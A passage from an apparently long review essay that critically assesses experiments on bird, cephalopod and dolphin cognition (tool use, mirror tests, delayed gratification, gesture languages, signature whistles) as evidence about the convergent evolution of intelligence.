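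Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied in 2023 that associations could explain the result. A crow that had learned which brackets come first, and which closing bracket goes with each opening one, could produce a nested sequence by pecking two opening brackets, then the partner of the one it had pecked most recently, then the only bracket left. This requires good short-term memory but no general rule about nesting. Liao and colleagues also tried three pairs of brackets, which makes the shortcut harder to use but does not rule it out.

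In 2024 the laboratory reported that three carrion crows could produce one to four calls in response to a numeral or a sound, then peck the screen to show they had finished. Their mistakes were usually off by one. The sound of the first call also predicted how many would follow, which suggests that the crow had settled on a number before it started. The simplest alternative is that the birds learned four separate vocal routines and attached one to each cue. Even that would require more vocal control than most animals have shown.

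A 2025 study from the same laboratory, by Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Nieder, tested two carrion crows on geometry. The crows saw six shapes and had to peck the odd one out. After practicing on obvious differences, they moved on to four-sided figures, one of which had a displaced corner. They found the odd one more easily among regular shapes, such as squares, than among irregular ones. Baboons in an earlier study had shown no such advantage, even after long training. The crows may be sensitive to right angles and parallel lines, or they may notice symmetry, which would make a distorted square stand out more.

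In 2020, Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor tested whether six keas could judge probabilities. Keas are the New Zealand parrots whose puzzle-solving helped Mussini estimate when parrot intelligence evolved. The birds first learned that black tokens earned food and orange ones did not. An experimenter then took one token from each of two transparent jars, hid one in each hand, and let the kea choose a hand. Keas preferred the token from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars held the same number of black ones. If a barrier kept the experimenter from reaching the lower part of a jar, they considered only the tokens above it. They also favored an experimenter who had shown a preference for picking black tokens. A bird could pass the first two tests by avoiding whichever accessible pile looked more orange, but this would not explain its choice between experimenters.

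The most famous parrot in this research was Alex, an African grey that Irene Pepperberg studied from 1977 until his death in 2007. Alex learned spoken labels for about 50 objects, seven colors, five shapes and small numbers. When Pepperberg showed him two objects and asked what was the same or different about them, he answered "color", "shape" or "matter" (meaning material). He was correct about four times in five, including with objects he had not seen before. He could also answer "none" when nothing matched.

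Skeptics compared Alex to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was watching people's faces to know when to stop tapping its hoof. To guard against such cues, Pepperberg mixed different kinds of questions and used testers who had not trained Alex on the task. Unconscious signals are also a weaker explanation for speech than for tapping, because Alex had to choose among many words, while the horse only needed to know when to stop. The more serious limitation is that Alex was one bird with decades of individual teaching.

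### Young ravens and apes on the same tests

Most of these experiments test one ability at a time, so a species might look impressive because researchers happened to choose tasks that suit it. A standard set of tests provides a fairer comparison. Researchers first used the Primate Cognition Test Battery to compare two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems and better on social ones. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tests for eight ravens they had hand-raised from the age of three weeks.

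The ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old, although one dropped out in the second round. They indicated their choices with their beaks. The battery covered six areas:

| Area | What the raven had to do, for example |
|---|---|
| Space | Find food under a cup after the experimenter had moved or rotated the cups |
| Quantity | Choose the larger of two amounts, including after the experimenter had added food to a covered one |
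| Causality | Infer from a rattle which cup held food, or pull an unbroken string instead of a cut one |
| Communication | Find food by following a person's gaze or pointing finger |
| Social learning | Open a device after watching a person do it |
| Theory of mind | Follow a person's gaze upwards, or choose the cup a person was trying to open |

"Theory of mind" normally means understanding what others think or want. Pika and colleagues kept the term as the test battery's label, but acknowledged that some tasks test only precursors of this ability and that following another's gaze is not the same as understanding its mind.

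The ravens scored about as well at four months as at 16, so repeated practice does not seem to have helped them much. They did about as well as the apes on quantity and theory of mind, slightly worse on causality and communication, and clearly worse on space. The species did not differ significantly on tasks where a chance score could not be calculated, such as social learning.

With eight ravens tested, finding no significant difference on the causal tasks is only weak evidence that they match chimpanzees. In the paper's statistical model, chimpanzees' estimated odds of choosing correctly on these tasks were about 1.45 times the ravens' odds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.5. At the upper end, if ravens chose correctly 60% of the time, chimpanzees would do so 79% of the time. On the spatial tasks, the estimated ratio is about 4.5. The evidence that the gap between ravens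 and apes varied from area to area is borderline, with a P value of 0.059, which the paper calls significant although the usual threshold is 0.05.

The ravens' poor spatial scores are surprising because ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have treated the experimenter as a rival for the food. This explanation might be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and if it is right, the test battery is a poor measure of spatial ability in ravens.

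Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons scored much like the great apes on the same battery, and chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use. If the tests barely separate apes from monkeys, matching the apes on them does not prove ape-level intelligence. Four species of parrot, including African greys like Alex, performed at chance in every area, but few researchers would conclude that parrots are that much less intelligent than ravens. The ravens were tested by the people who had raised them, and the parrots were not, so familiarity with people may explain much of the difference.

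It may also have helped the ravens pick up unconscious cues from the experimenter, who usually hid the food, sat facing the bird and scored its choice on the spot. A second observer checked the scores on video only for gaze following. The study is still the most direct comparison of a bird with great apes, and it supports the view that ravens do about as well as apes on several kinds of simple problem, but it did not test whether they can match apes on harder ones.

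### The mirror test

The mirror test, which Gordon Gallup introduced with chimpanzees in 1970, is meant to show whether an animal recognizes itself. Researchers let the animal get used to a mirror, then put a colored mark on a part of its body that it can see only in the reflection. The animal passes if it uses the mirror to touch or remove the mark.

In *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (2008), Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün gave the mirror test to five hand-raised Eurasian magpies. They put a sticker on each bird's throat, where black feathers hid a black sticker but not a yellow or red one. In half of the trials, they replaced the mirror with a non-reflective plate. Two magpies directed significantly more actions at the sticker when it was colored and the mirror was present, and stopped once they had removed the sticker. Prior and colleagues concluded that self-recognition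 had evolved separately in birds and mammals.

Later studies have mostly failed to find mirror self-recognition in corvids. In *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014) tested nine jackdaws, which tried to remove a sticker from their throats about as often without a mirror as with one. Soler and colleagues suggested that birds can feel stickers on their sensitive throat feathers. In a close replication with eight magpies, none passed the mark test, and the birds touched themselves more in front of a sheet of cardboard than in front of the mirror.

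*A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of ten ravens and six azure-winged magpies passed the mirror test. It also lists earlier results for the crow family, and the list adds up to 7 passes among 98 birds. Six of the seven come from two studies, the one by Prior and colleagues and one in which four of six Indian house crows passed. Another team tested five house crows, and none passed. All seven passes involved stickers. None of the 42 birds passed when marked with dye, chalk or powder, which they would be less likely to feel.

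Touch alone cannot explain the original magpie result, because the black stickers should have felt the same as the colored ones. The replication doesn't refute that result. If one magpie in five could pass, a test of five birds would produce at least two passes about 26% of the time, and a test of eight would produce none about 17% of the time. The replication also used wild-caught magpies, which may have been more frightened. But the original finding rests on two birds and needs a successful replication, which nobody has produced for magpies. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, still list mirror recognition among crows' abilities, citing only the two positive studies. Parrots do not strengthen the case, since *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* lists keas and Goffin's cockatoos among the species with negative results.

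Failing the mirror test may be only weak evidence of low intelligence. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) points out that even in species that sometimes pass, only about 30 to 40% of individuals do. Gorillas generally failed, perhaps because they avoid looking directly at faces, but Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, passed. In a study that Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe, only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years passed, compared with 60 to 85% of Western middle-class children at 20 months.

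Passing the mirror test may not require much intelligence. Cleaner wrasses, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, have passed it, and *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* reports that they can quickly come to recognize their reflection. Some researchers reject the fish results. If the results are correct, though, the test does not measure an ability that requires a large brain, so even a reliable magpie result would be weak evidence of convergence on ape-level cognition.

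Animals that fail the mirror test may still treat their reflection differently from another animal. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe an experiment with roosters, which usually call out at the sight of a hawk when another chicken is nearby but stay silent when alone. When researchers projected a hawk's shadow onto the ceiling, the roosters called out if they could see another bird behind glass, but not if they saw their own reflection. Chickens fail the standard mirror test, but these roosters evidently did not mistake their reflection for another chicken.

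### Small samples of hand-raised birds

The experiments with the ravens, the bracket-pecking crows and Alex have between one and eight subjects each. Samples this small are a poor basis for deciding what proportion of ravens can plan or whether ravens are better at it than orangutans. They can be enough to show that a raven's brain is capable of something, provided that the individual results are solid. A bird that picks the right token 36 times out of 36 is not doing so by luck, however few other birds were tested.

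The argument from convergence depends mostly on what birds can do. Even one parrot that can learn to say in what respect two unfamiliar objects match shows that evolution has produced a parrot brain capable of it. By that standard, it is well established that crows and cockatoos can make or combine tools to solve new problems, that ravens can choose an object and keep it for use hours later, and that both crows and parrots can learn rules about number and other abstract properties and apply them to new cases. Researchers are much less certain what the birds understand while doing these things, and still dispute whether ravens imagine the future, whether crows grasp recursion and whether jays consider what other jays know or want. The evidence that magpies recognize themselves in mirrors is even weaker.

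Training and a lifetime with people may give a hand-raised bird skills that it would never develop in the wild. Those skills still depend on a brain that evolved without human help, but they may lead us to overestimate how much complex cognition wild birds use. The tools that wild New Caledonian crows make are less spectacular than Betty's hook once seemed, but they are important because no experimenter taught the crows to make them.

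## Experiments with octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses are more distantly related to humans than crows are, so intelligence in octopuses would be especially good evidence of convergence. But researchers know much less about how intelligent octopuses are. Biologists have tested crows and parrots on planning, numbers, geometry and probability, while many octopus experiments test only whether an animal can learn to choose the right object or open a container.

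### Learning by watching

In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained common octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one. The correct ball had a piece of fish behind it, and the wrong one gave a 12-volt shock. *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses* (Boal, 1996) reports that 18 animals learned to choose red and nine to choose white, and that all were correct on the last ten of their 40 trials. Untrained octopuses in the next tank then watched four trials. When these observers got their own pair of balls, they usually attacked the color they had seen the trained octopus attack. According to India Environment Portal's *Not just any old mollusc*, they learned faster than the animals they had watched and still did well five days later.

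The result was surprising because octopuses mostly live alone. Evolution is unlikely to have given them a special talent for learning from one another, so if they can do it, they probably use a more general ability.

Critics soon offered a simpler explanation, that seeing another octopus attack a white ball might just make white balls more interesting to the observer, without teaching it that they lead to food. A preference for red could also explain part of the result. In Boal's figures, untrained octopuses chose red 53% of the time on the first day and 78% on the fifth. Observers that still chose red after five days might have done so anyway, so the ones that learned to choose white are more important as evidence.

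Boal also worried that experimenters who held the objects by hand might give away the answer, as people had with Clever Hans. Boal stood behind barriers and tried to train four California two-spot octopuses to choose between two kinds of shell, but found no evidence of learning. However, Boal used a different species and different objects, and a team in the 1960s had succeeded without holding the objects. That team fixed shapes to a bar across the tank, and their octopuses reached 93% correct within 250 trials on the easier of two tasks. Another team repeated the watching experiment with consistent results, but Boal notes that they published only an abstract, which is weak support for such a surprising claim.

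Better-controlled experiments have also given mixed results on reversal learning, in which the trainer swaps the right and wrong answers each time the animal masters them. An animal that improves with each swap has learned something about the task as a whole. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, pointed out that extra training, strong punishment or cues from the experimenter could have produced the earlier successes. They tested four octopuses without punishment, and only one improved over repeated swaps. In a later experiment, where octopuses had to choose between left and right, most failed to learn even the original task until a visual signal marked their mistakes. After that, they improved with each swap. Some of the failures may therefore reflect poor training methods more than a lack of ability.

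### A puzzle that keeps changing

An octopus can learn to open a jar by repeating whatever movement worked last time. In *Pull or Push?*, Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) made it harder to succeed this way by changing the puzzle whenever an octopus had mastered it.

Seven wild-caught common octopuses first learned to open an L-shaped box with shrimp inside. The experimenters then put up a partition and pushed one arm of the L through a tight hole in it, leaving the other arm on the far side. Octopuses usually pull hard on what they grab and don't let go, but pulling alone would not get the box through, so the animal had to lever it around its corner. The partition was transparent in the first version of the task and opaque in the second. In the third, the far arm of the L pointed down instead of up, and in the fourth it pointed in one of four directions at random.

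All seven octopuses eventually passed every version. Passing meant succeeding in at least 80% of a day's trials, on three consecutive days for the first two versions and on one day for the others. The octopuses worked more slowly after the partition became opaque and again after the box was turned upside down, but five of the seven passed the upside-down version on their first day. Six passed the random version on their first day. Two of the random version's four directions were new to them, but their success rate and speed did not differ significantly between directions.

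Richter and colleagues conclude that the animals had a general strategy. They also argue that octopuses using trial and error would have performed equally well on every version. This is unconvincing, because such an animal would also slow down when its old movements stopped working. An octopus might keep twisting the box until it gives, which would be a flexible skill but would not require understanding the box's shape.

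Puzzle-box tests also partly measure curiosity. Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023), in *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, found that octopuses that approached new objects more readily were more likely to open a box, but did not solve it any sooner than the others.

### Cuttlefish that wait for better food

Alexandra Schnell and colleagues adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. In their version, described in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), a cuttlefish could eat a piece of prawn immediately or wait for a live grass shrimp, which it preferred. If it ate the prawn, it lost the shrimp. The delay started at 10 seconds and increased in steps of 10.

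All six cuttlefish waited for the shrimp, with maximum delays of 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp's chamber never opened, they took the prawn without waiting, so they were not just ignoring food they liked less. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* compares their self-control with that of chimpanzees, though some large-brained vertebrates can wait for several minutes.

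The cuttlefish then learned whether a dark grey or a white marker led to food, and had to relearn it when the researchers switched the reward. The animals that learned faster had also waited longer for the shrimp. Schnell and colleagues interpret this as a link between self-control and intelligence, which researchers had previously found only in humans and chimpanzees. But two other cuttlefish refused to take part, and with only six animals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation could arise because some cuttlefish were calmer in captivity and did better at everything.

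The waiting is better established, but it may be a specialized ability. In the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast-Learning Cuttlefish Pass Snacking Test*, Schnell notes that cuttlefish spend most of their time sitting still in camouflage and expose themselves to predators whenever they hunt. Such an animal benefits from waiting for good prey. Self-control is useful for planning, but an animal that waits for prey doesn't necessarily plan.

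### Memory and number

Cuttlefish can apparently remember what they ate, where they ate it and how long ago. Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues first reported this in 2013. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues used the same kind of test in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021) to compare six young adults with six animals near the end of their lives.

The cuttlefish first learned that prawn meat was available again one hour after a meal, and live shrimp, which nearly all of them preferred, after three hours. During the test, the researchers moved the two feeding places every day. To choose correctly at the second meal, a cuttlefish had to remember where each food had been at the first meal that day and how much time had passed. The researchers put the food in the water only after the cuttlefish had chosen, so it could not choose by sight or smell. Both age groups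 reached the standard of eight correct choices out of ten.

The researchers call this memory "episodic-like" because they cannot tell whether a cuttlefish consciously relives the meal. Hunger may also give the cuttlefish an easier way to judge the time. It is hungrier after three hours than after one, so it could learn to look for shrimp when very hungry and prawn when less hungry, though it would still have to remember that day's feeding places. This kind of memory does not seem to require great intelligence, since Schnell and colleagues cite positive results for rats and zebrafish, and one study that found no evidence of it in great apes.

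*Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* describes a more carefully controlled test. Cuttlefish learned to approach one visual cue if they had seen a crab earlier and another if they had only smelled it. They could do this after three hours, but failed when the researchers replaced the crab with a shrimp. They had apparently learned separate associations with the sight and smell of crab rather than a general rule about seeing and smelling, and a test that used only crab could easily have missed this. In a second experiment, the researchers trained cuttlefish with crabs, shrimps and fish, and the animals then succeeded with new items, which is good evidence that they had learned the general rule.

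Cuttlefish's ability to distinguish numbers is weaker evidence of intelligence. In 2016 Tsang-I Yang and Chuan-Chin Chiao, at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, offered young cuttlefish two groups of live shrimp. Without any training, the cuttlefish preferred two shrimp to one, three to two, four to three and five to four. Five is fairly hard to tell from four, but the cuttlefish may have responded to the larger group's size and movement instead of its number. Bees and small fish can also distinguish numbers.

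Cuttlefish sometimes choose one shrimp over two. Yang and Chiao found that hungry cuttlefish preferred one large shrimp to two small ones, while well-fed ones preferred the two small ones. In *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, Kuo and Chiao (2020) gave cuttlefish a small reward six times in a row for choosing one shrimp over none. Afterwards, the animals chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Others that had only eaten six small shrimp still preferred two, so fullness did not explain the change. These choices are flexible, but associative learning could also produce them, much as it made the token valuable to Lind's simulated ravens.

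### Coconut shells and hunting with fish

The best-known evidence of octopus planning comes from the wild. Julian Finn and colleagues reported in 2009 that veined octopuses in Indonesia pick up halved coconut shells and carry them across the open sea floor. Over more than 500 hours of diving, they watched about 20 octopuses and saw four carry shells under their bodies for up to 20 meters. An octopus carrying shells has to walk stiffly on its arm tips, which is slow and leaves it exposed. The shells are useful only later, when it stops and hides inside them.

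People discard these shells, so octopuses can't have evolved an instinct specifically for coconuts. But they could have an instinct to carry any hollow object that makes a good shelter, just as New Caledonian crows habitually bend twigs. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Grow Smart and Die Young* that an octopus might instead keep the shells because it once escaped a predator while using them, and they call for controlled experiments to rule this out. The ravens' planning results are more convincing because the experimenters knew what each bird had learned and could vary the delay.

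Some octopuses also hunt with fish. Amodio and colleagues could cite only preliminary observations from the Great Barrier Reef, where nobody had seen an octopus catch prey while hunting in these groups. In 2024 Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues published a much more detailed study of day octopuses in the Red Sea, using three-dimensional tracking and field experiments. The fish, especially goatfish, explored and largely determined where the group went, while the octopus determined whether and when the group moved. Octopuses sometimes punched their partners, and how often they did so depended on the make-up of the group.

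Sampaio's team sees signs of social intelligence in this. Some of the same pattern would appear if an octopus just followed active fish to food and hit those that got in its way, but even that would require it to respond differently to different partners. At the least, an octopus can respond flexibly to other animals even though it spends little time with its own kind.

### Few species and few controls

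Cephalopods include around 800 species, but most of the laboratory work described here used only the common octopus and two kinds of cuttlefish. Experiments that test for more than simple learning usually use four to twelve animals. Studies of ravens and parrots also use small samples, but researchers have given those birds many more kinds of test, often with controls designed to answer earlier criticism. No cephalopod has taken a broad set of tests like the one given to ravens and apes, so comparisons with chimpanzees are usually based on similar performance on one task.

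In a 2021 review, *How intelligent is a cephalopod?*, Schnell, Piero Amodio and two colleagues argue that flexible behavior alone should not count as evidence of complex cognition, because simpler mechanisms can also produce it. They describe many recent claims about planning or understanding other minds as largely anecdotal. These critics work in the field themselves, and Schnell led the experiments on waiting and on memory in old age. Even so, *Towards an Integrated Study of Camouflage and Cognition in Cephalopods* (2025) cites Schnell and Amodio's work to support the claim that cephalopods and vertebrates have "similarly complex cognition". That may be true, but it goes well beyond the present evidence.

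It seems reasonably well established that octopuses can adapt a learned skill to changed problems, and that cuttlefish can learn a general rule, combine several kinds of information in memory and wait for better food. It is unknown whether any cephalopod plans or reasons as well as a crow.

### Living fast and dying young

Octopuses and cuttlefish fit poorly with two common theories of why intelligence evolves. The social intelligence hypothesis holds that large brains evolved to manage relationships within groups. Biologists also link large brains to slow development and long lives, because an animal must live long enough to benefit from a brain that takes years to grow and train. Apes, crows, parrots, elephants and dolphins broadly fit both ideas. But most octopuses and cuttlefish live for less than two years, never care for their hatched young and form no lasting bonds. Many die after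 a single breeding period, and cannibalism is common.

Amodio and colleagues favor the hypothesis that coleoids became intelligent after losing their shells and moving into more complicated habitats. They think losing the shell also explains why coleoids live short lives, because an animal that predators will probably eat soon does better to breed early than to invest in a long life. As support, they note that *Nautilus*, which kept its shell, lives for up to 20 years and breeds repeatedly. Vampire squids, which live in deep water with few predators, also breed more than once.

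Like cephalopods, several groups of sea slugs independently lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they evolved defenses such as poison instead of large brains. Amodio and colleagues think cephalopods may have differed because their brains had already grown before they lost their shells. If so, losing a shell helped intelligence evolve only in a lineage that already had a fairly good brain.

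Comparisons across species give the theory some support. ScienceAlert describes a study in *iScience* that tested a model in which solitary animals evolve large brains if their surroundings are rich enough to reward learning. Data from octopuses, squids and cuttlefish fit the model, but they show only a correlation. If intelligence can evolve without complex societies or long childhoods, it depends on fewer special circumstances, which is a point in favor of Non-hard Intelligence.

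A short, solitary life may still limit how much intelligence an animal can acquire. An octopus has only a year or two to learn and no parent to learn from, and what it discovers is usually lost when it dies. Alex the parrot, by contrast, had decades of daily teaching. The old cuttlefish in the memory test suggest that time is a constraint, because they were still learning well shortly before they died. They made as many correct choices as the young adults and reached the required standard sooner, yet died on average about 26 days after finishing. Other studies, however, have found that aged cuttlefish remember less after a day's delay.

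A short life cannot be the whole explanation, however. Ravens scored about as well at four months as at 16 months, so an animal does not need a long life to do well on simple tests of reasoning. The effects of the brain and the way of life are also hard to separate, because natural selection would not favor a brain that becomes useful only after five years in an animal that dies after one. The octopus brain may have its own limits, which evolved because octopuses live so briefly.

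The octopus's failure to become more intelligent is some evidence that it is hard to get from an octopus-like nervous system to something more general if the obstacle lies in how the brain is built, but little evidence if the main obstacle is predators and early death. Lengthening octopuses' lives could help to show which obstacle matters more. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky found that female octopuses began eating again and lived longer if he removed their optic glands after they had laid eggs. These glands release the hormones that normally cause a mother to stop eating and die. Researchers could keep training such animals through the extra months and see whether they go on to master harder problems.

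## Experiments and field studies with dolphins and other whales

Unlike octopuses, dolphins can survive for decades, grow up beside their mothers and spend their lives in groups, so they have time to learn and others to learn from. Most laboratory evidence about whale intelligence comes from one species, the bottlenose dolphin. Bauer, Cook and Harley (2020), in *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, warn that many experiments had only one or two subjects.

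### Sentences made of gestures

Louis Herman ran a dolphin laboratory in Honolulu for more than 30 years. *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) describes how two dolphins there learned artificial languages. Akeakamai learned a trainer's arm and hand gestures, and Phoenix learned computer-generated sounds. In Akeakamai's language the destination came first, so "hoop pipe fetch" meant "take the pipe to the hoop" and "pipe hoop fetch" meant the reverse. Both dolphins could use word order to interpret sentences of up to five words. *Dolphins Are Getting the Word From Trainers*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Akeakamai got 23 of 24 test sentences right, and that the dolphins did only slightly worse when a command contained a new word.

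Herman also tested whether a gesture could make Akeakamai think of an object that was not there. The trainer named an object and added a sign for "question", and Akeakamai pressed one paddle if the object was in her tank and another if it was not. With one object in the tank, she was right on 92% of 36 trials when the named object was there and 94% of 18 trials when it was not. With three objects in the tank, her scores fell to 72% and 78%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

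Some sentences broke the rules, such as "person ball hoop fetch", which has one object too many. Akeakamai usually picked out a valid command within it, such as "take the hoop to the person". When a trainer told the dolphins to move something immovable, such as a window, they usually stayed where they were.

Herman concluded that the dolphins understood grammar, but critics thought they had learned a simpler set of associations. A dolphin could succeed by learning that the first sign gives the destination, the second-to-last the object to move, and the last the action. That is still an abstract rule, because it works for objects the dolphin has never seen paired, but it is far from human grammar. The dolphins also never composed sentences of their own. Sea lions have followed new combinations of gestures too, according to Bauer and colleagues, although their brains are only about as large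 as their body size predicts. Either the task requires less intelligence than it seems to, or sea lions are smarter than their brain size suggests.

### Imitation and invention on command

Herman's four later dolphins learned a gesture that meant "imitate". One dolphin performed an action, and the trainer then told a second dolphin either to copy it or to do something else, so always copying would not work. The dolphins also copied people, raising their tails when a person raised a leg. Bauer and colleagues report that dolphins copied some entirely new actions on the first attempt, and could wait up to 80 seconds before copying. A partial replication found no copying of new actions. Bauer and colleagues think this could be because the animals had different experience.

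Dolphins are also good vocal mimics. *Vocal mimicry of computer-generated sounds and vocal labeling of objects* (1984) describes a dolphin that learned to copy artificial sounds unlike any of its few habitual whistles. Dolphins are among the very few animals that imitate both sounds and actions well. Apes, our closest relatives, are poor at imitating sounds, so in this respect dolphins are more like parrots than apes.

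Another gesture, "create", meant that a dolphin should perform any action it chose, and a different one if the trainer repeated the sign. When the trainer combined "create" with a sign for "together", two dolphins performed the same unrehearsed action in close synchrony. Herman's team could not find a clear leader on video, but thought one dolphin was probably imitating the other very quickly.

In another test, Phoenix had to remember her own actions. The trainer told her to do one of five things to a floating object, such as leap over it, and then gave three more signs, each meaning either "repeat" or "don't repeat". She completed about 80% of 160 such sequences correctly. If all possible sequences were equally common, a dolphin that chose randomly among the five actions, or one that always repeated itself, would complete only one in eight correctly.

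The evidence for planning is weaker. Bauer and colleagues describe dolphins that earned a fish by dropping four weights into a device. They carried the weights one at a time when the device was close, but several at once when it was farther. In a second task, two devices returned the weight after use and a third kept it, so a dolphin earned the most fish by using the third one last. The dolphins learned to do this, but an animal that learns the best order over many trials may not be looking ahead. The ravens' first-trial choices are better evidence of foresight, though they too have an associative explanation.

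### A dolphin that declined difficult trials

In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues tested whether a dolphin named Natua knew when he was unsure (described in Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019, *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*). Natua heard a tone and gave one response if it was exactly 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third response let him skip to an easy trial. He skipped most often at around 2,085 hertz, close to the point where he could no longer tell a lower tone from the 2,100-hertz one. He also tended to swim slowly and waggle his head on these trials, according to observers who did not know which tone he had heard.

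Natua may have learned to skip tones just below 2,100 hertz without being aware of any doubt, because those tones had often led to mistakes and lost rewards. Smith and colleagues reply that the dolphin cannot recognize a tone so close to the high one, so it cannot serve as a separate cue. That is not quite certain, because a dolphin in Herman's laboratory detected differences in pitch of 0.1 to 0.2%, and 2,085 hertz is 0.7% below 2,100. But Natua heard his tones about a minute apart and had to judge them from memory, which is harder.

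Later experiments with monkeys dealt with this objection better. In one, macaques chose whether to take a memory test when they could see nothing they might have learned to avoid from past errors. They declined the test far more often when the experimenter had shown them nothing to remember. Smith and colleagues say the field now largely accepts that some animals monitor their own certainty. However, the best evidence comes from monkeys, and the dolphin result is still based on one animal doing one task.

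### Dolphins and belugas at the mirror

Dolphins cannot touch a mark on their own bodies, so researchers who give them the mirror test have to judge whether the dolphins are turning the mark towards the mirror. In 2001 Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported that two bottlenose dolphins did this. *Is Dolphin Cognition Special?* (Güntürkün, 2014) describes several weaknesses in the study. The first dolphin's pool had other reflective walls, and the dolphin began to spend more time at the mirror even after the researchers had only pretended to mark it. In a second experiment, a marked dolphin spent extra time at the mirror's location, but much of that time seemed to come from trials when the mirror was covered or missing.

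Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues then ran a better test in *Through the looking glass* (2022). They drew a ring around each eye of four dolphins, using yellow dye on one side and transparent dye on the other. Both sides should have felt the same, so a dolphin that preferred to show the yellow side was probably responding to what it saw. Three dolphins spent more time at the mirror when they had a yellow ring. The fourth ignored the mirror and turned its yellow side towards the underside of the water's surface, which also reflects. The three males usually swam counterclockwise, which exposed their right eyes to the mirror, but the group's overall preference for the right side reversed when the yellow ring was on the left. At the one site where the team could check, dolphins did not look longer at a companion with a yellow ring, so they were not simply attracted to yellow rings.

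This is stronger evidence than the original study, although the looks lasted only about a second and a half on average, and the increase in looking with the right eye was not significant when the right eye had the yellow ring. Other results are less convincing. *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins* reports that one young dolphin passed five of nine mark tests and another passed one of three. But in two of the five passes, the marker had malfunctioned and the mark was partly or completely invisible.

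Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analyzed recordings of four belugas from 2001. Two of them took mark tests, and one, Natasha, passed one of her 13 usable tests, though she came to the mirror after marking in only three. In the test she passed, she turned the marked side to the mirror for 85% of her time there, up from 35% before marking. She also repeatedly pressed the marked spot against the mirror, which suggests she may have felt the mark. Small fish have apparently passed the mirror test, so even a secure result in dolphins would be weak evidence about whether they match apes.

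### Whistles that work like names

A young bottlenose dolphin develops a signature whistle, a distinctive call that identifies it to others. Wild dolphins' whistles resemble those of their local population more than those of a captive colony. *Vocal production learning in mammals revisited* treats this as a sign that dolphins learn their whistles partly from one another, though other differences between wild and captive animals could explain it.

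Dolphins also copy each other's signature whistles. *Vocal copying of individually distinctive signature whistles in bottlenose dolphins* (King, Sayigh and colleagues, 2013) found that most copying was between close companions, such as mothers and calves, when they were apart. The copies differed slightly from the originals, so a listener could tell that the caller was not the whistle's owner.

To test whether copying a dolphin's whistle works as a way to address it, Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played synthetic whistles to wild dolphins off Scotland, also in 2013. A dolphin was much more likely to call back when it heard a copy of its own whistle than when it heard a companion's or a stranger's. *Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)* points out that dolphins in some earlier playback studies might only have been distinguishing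 familiar sounds from unfamiliar ones. That explanation is less likely for King and Janik's result because they also played companions' whistles, which were familiar too.

*From emotional signals to symbols* notes that some researchers have disputed whether signature whistles exist. If the standard view is right and they do, a dolphin can learn a sound that stands for a particular individual and use it to get that individual's attention. Güntürkün notes that some parrots do the same. Signature whistles are not evidence that wild dolphins talk about absent companions or have words for fish or sharks.

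### How foraging habits and songs spread

Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges over their snouts while searching the sea floor for food. Patterson and Mann (2011), in *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation*, found out why by dragging sponges along the bottom themselves. The fish this disturbed hide in sharp rubble and lack a swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that makes most fish easy to detect by echolocation. The dolphins therefore have to dig for these fish, and the sponge protects their snouts.

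*Why Do Dolphins Carry Sponges?* (Mann, Sargeant and colleagues, 2008) reports that only some of the dolphins in the bay use sponges. The habit passes mainly from mothers to their calves, and more often to daughters than to sons. In shelling, a dolphin chases a fish into a large empty shell, carries the shell to the surface and shakes the fish into its mouth. Sonja Wild and colleagues reported in 2020 that shelling spreads mainly between associates other than mother and calf. They compared the dolphins' social ties, genetic relationships and habitats, and found that social ties best explained which dolphins took it up. But among the more than a thousand dolphins in their surveys, they had seen only 19 do it, 42 times in all.

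Güntürkün considers sponge use a modest achievement compared with the tool use of primates, parrots and crows, which make tools and adapt them to new problems. Sponge use matters because dolphins learn this useful technique from one another in the wild.

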